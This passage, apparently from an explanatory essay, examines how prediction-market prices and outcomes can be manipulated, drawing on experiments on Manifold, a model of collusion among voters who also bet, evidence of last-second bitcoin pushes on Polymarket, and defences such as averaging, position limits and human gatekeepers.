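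The initial gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Excluding markets that had already settled, 59% of the initial gap remained after 60 days.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, prices had reversed 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. The reversal was 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% in the others, although this difference was only weakly significant. Traders who can check another forecast have less reason to treat the price as evidence.

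The two experiments had different results partly because their traders knew different things. Traders in the laboratory had reliable information about the asset and reason to expect manipulation. On Manifold, a trader who saw a price rise from 50% to 55% might reasonably have thought that somebody had new information.

Correcting the Manifold prices also paid very little. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. If $2 moved a price from 50% to 55%, and 50% was the correct probability, someone who moved it back would expect to gain about 10 cents, in a currency that users could only give to charity.

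The effect also appeared in a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in these markets by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and prices in the "yes" group were still higher on each of the next six days. The push seemed to fade faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. A trader who reversed such a push would still have earned only about 60 cents on average.

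Their simulations suggest that prices may not fully recover even if nobody mistakes the manipulator's trades for information. With 11 cautious traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, prices recovered only about 40% of the way. Each trader was willing to bet only part of her limited money against the manipulator. When the traders all agreed on the probability beforehand, the price was much harder to move.

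Neither experiment shows what would happen to the tram contract. Its traders would have far more to gain from correcting the price than Manifold's users did, but the firm could also spend far more than the researchers did. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that price changes of the same size might last longer in very large markets, because reversing them takes more money and a big buyer seems better informed. They also note that they bet only once in each market, while a real manipulator could trade repeatedly.

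The possibility of manipulation can do harm even if nobody attempts it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, in which managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Merely suspecting manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies. A city that suspects the tram firm of manipulation might ignore an unmanipulated price of 70 cents and lose a good tram line.

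### Changing the event or its record

A contract might pay $1 if a research institute's map shows that a besieged town has fallen by Friday. A soldier who has heard about a secret plan to attack on Thursday can buy the contract at 20 cents. The people who sell to him lose money, and his buying may warn the town's defenders by raising the price, but it also makes the price a better forecast.

The soldier's general could buy the contract and order an assault to win the bet, which would change the event itself. The editor of the map could buy it and mark the town as captured while the defenders still hold it, which would change the record of the event. The soldier changes neither the event nor the record.

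Someone who holds N contracts gains from outcome manipulation if

N × $1 × (increase in the chance of a payout) > cost,

where the cost includes the expected punishment. If the editor holds 50,000 contracts and can raise the chance of a payout from 20% to 100%, a false map is worth $40,000 to her. For a contract on whether a chief executive will say "blockchain" during an earnings call, the cost of saying the word is close to zero, so even a small bet could give him a reason to say it.

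Hanson's argument is little help against someone who can change the outcome. The tram contract is still worth 50 cents after the firm pushes its price to 60, so selling it is profitable. But a trader who sells the town contract at 90 cents because she knows the town is still standing loses money if the editor changes the map. If she suspects the editor's plan, she does better to buy.

A threat to change an event can also move a price. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a company that provides trading services asks an organisation for a $500,000 grant in return for work worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its existing services if the vote fails. Traders who believe the threat lower the FAIL price from $1 to 96.5 cents. The PASS price of 99 cents is then more than 2% higher, and the grant goes through. Both prices are correct, but the company might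 never have made the demand if the organisation were known to refuse such demands.

### Voters who can also bet

The outcomes of some markets depend on the opinions of people who can trade in them. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a 2016 paper by Chakraborty and Das, models this situation. It gives the example of Augur, a platform where bets are settled by the votes of users who may have bets of their own.

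In their model, Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of, say, a university course. A contract pays $1 if both vote "good", 50 cents if they disagree, and nothing if both vote "bad". Its price starts at 50 cents. Alice trades first, then Bob may get a chance to trade, and finally both vote. Bob votes honestly if he hasn't traded, but anyone who has traded casts whichever vote pays best.

If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice end up colluding without talking. Suppose Alice thinks Bob probably likes the course, and the market uses the logarithmic rule with b at $100. She raises the price to 80 cents, and Bob infers from this that she will vote "good". He then raises the price to $1 and votes "good" too. She makes $47 and he makes $22.

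She stops at 80 cents so that Bob has no incentive to vote against her. At 90 cents, he would make only $11 by agreeing with her but $51 by voting "bad" and moving the price to 50 cents. At 80 cents, both choices earn him $22.

Bob's opinion of the course affects neither his trade nor his vote. The final price of $1 predicts the votes perfectly, but a student choosing courses learns nothing from it about Bob's opinion.

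If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice mainly has to predict his honest vote. She then sets the price at the average payout she expects, so the price carries information, although her own vote may still be dishonest. Under the logarithmic rule, she does this only if the chance of Bob trading is below 20% when she has no idea what he thinks of the course, or below about 2% when she is 75% sure. In the second case, the informative price is above 80 cents. Bob would vote against her at that price if he traded, so even a small chance of him trading makes her prefer the collusive price.

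When there are only two voters, each has a lot of influence on the result. Chakraborty and Das expect people to have less incentive to manipulate when each person has only a small effect.

### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opens every five minutes. Until August, each contract settled on a single reading of a price that combined data from many exchanges.

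A trader who holds "up" contracts can buy bitcoin just before the close to raise the price used to settle them. Suppose she has 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if they win, and her purchase raises their chance of paying from 50% to 65%. Their expected payout rises by $3,000. If she buys $1 million of bitcoin and sells it shortly afterwards for 0.05% less, she loses $500 on the bitcoin.

Dai and colleagues found signs of such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the net flow of orders in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was largest when the contract was near 50 cents and a small push could decide the result. In those windows, the price of bitcoin then reversed about a quarter of its last-moment movement within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by news would normally persist.

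Dai and colleagues then looked at roughly 1,600 windows with unusually large orders at the end. When those orders went against a side that had at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This doesn't prove intent, since a large enough order can reverse a result whatever the trader's reason for placing it. But they argue that traders weren't just hedging, because a contract that is almost certain to pay leaves very little risk to hedge.

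Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. In the suspicious windows, these accounts made $8.2 million while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. In the other windows, the accounts broke even. The $8.2 million is an uncertain estimate of what manipulators made, because the researchers chose the accounts by their profits in the suspicious windows, and some of the owners may just have been lucky.

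A later rule change provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which for the five-minute contract soon covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had only a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer decided results. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the change made only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. These accounts were chosen for their past profits, so they would probably have done worse anyway, but that doesn't explain why the pattern in bitcoin trading changed too.

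A longer window also seems to protect the contract from manipulation. Polymarket's 15-minute version used the same settlement rule, but orders in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price over 15 minutes, so a small push is less likely to decide the bet.

### Decision makers who trade

Letting decision makers trade, one of Hanson's remedies for decision selection bias, can also give them a reason to make a worse decision.

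Suppose a contract on a product launching by June trades at 60 cents, and the manager in charge knows the chance is only 20%. She will get a $500 bonus if it launches on time. On a market that uses the logarithmic rule with b at $500, she can bring the price down to 20 cents by buying 896 "no" contracts, which would give everyone who relies on the price a much better forecast.

But her contracts pay $896 if the launch is late, which is more than her bonus, so she now prefers a delay even if her team could still finish on time. Her trade reflected an honest estimate that the launch had a 20% chance of being on time, but making the trade may reduce that chance to zero. A clerk who knew about the problems but had no control over the launch could have corrected the price without creating this risk.

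A position limit of 400 contracts would leave the manager with a reason to launch on time, since the bonus would be worth more than her bet. It would also stop her from moving the price below about 40 cents, so other people would still think a timely launch is twice as likely as she thinks it is.

### Rules and defences

American law requires contracts on regulated exchanges to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, reaffirmed this rule for event contracts in a 2026 advisory. Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the problem the rule is meant to prevent.

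Such contracts are nevertheless spreading. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index in April 2026, and Kalshi listed 15-minute contracts on gold and silver in August. The Nasdaq options last a day or longer and settle on the exchange's closing auction, so evidence from five-minute bitcoin contracts may not apply to them.

Averaging is already common in some of these markets. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts use the 60-second average, and the futures exchange CME settles its hourly event contracts on the average price over the last 30 seconds or minute. But an average responds slowly to real news. Suppose the city judges the tram firm by its contract's average price over seven days. The contract trades at 65 cents for six days. On the seventh, an engineer finds a serious fault and the price falls to 30 cents. The average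 is still 60 cents, and the firm gets the work. Averaging also doesn't protect against the editor's false map or the chief executive's single word.

Position limits make it harder to manipulate a price or to profit from changing an outcome, but they also restrict the traders who would correct the price. If no trader in the tram market could hold more than 50,000 contracts, someone who discovered that the price was 10 cents too high could earn at most $5,000, which might not pay for the research. The firm could still try to get around the limit by trading through ten accounts.

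An exchange could ban people who can influence an event or who have secret knowledge of it. A ban would remove an obvious temptation for the general and the map's editor, although friends could still trade for them. Banning the soldier would protect the people he would trade with, and perhaps a military secret, but it would also keep useful information out of the price.

Human gatekeepers can deal with problems that no trading rule covers, such as vague proposals and threats. They can also require contracts that bind proposers to do the work they promise. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* calls human review the only defence its author knows of that could address all the attacks it describes. But the gatekeepers could approve their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's. If city officials decide which tram firms the market may consider, a firm might find it cheaper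 to bribe an official than to buy 500,000 contracts.
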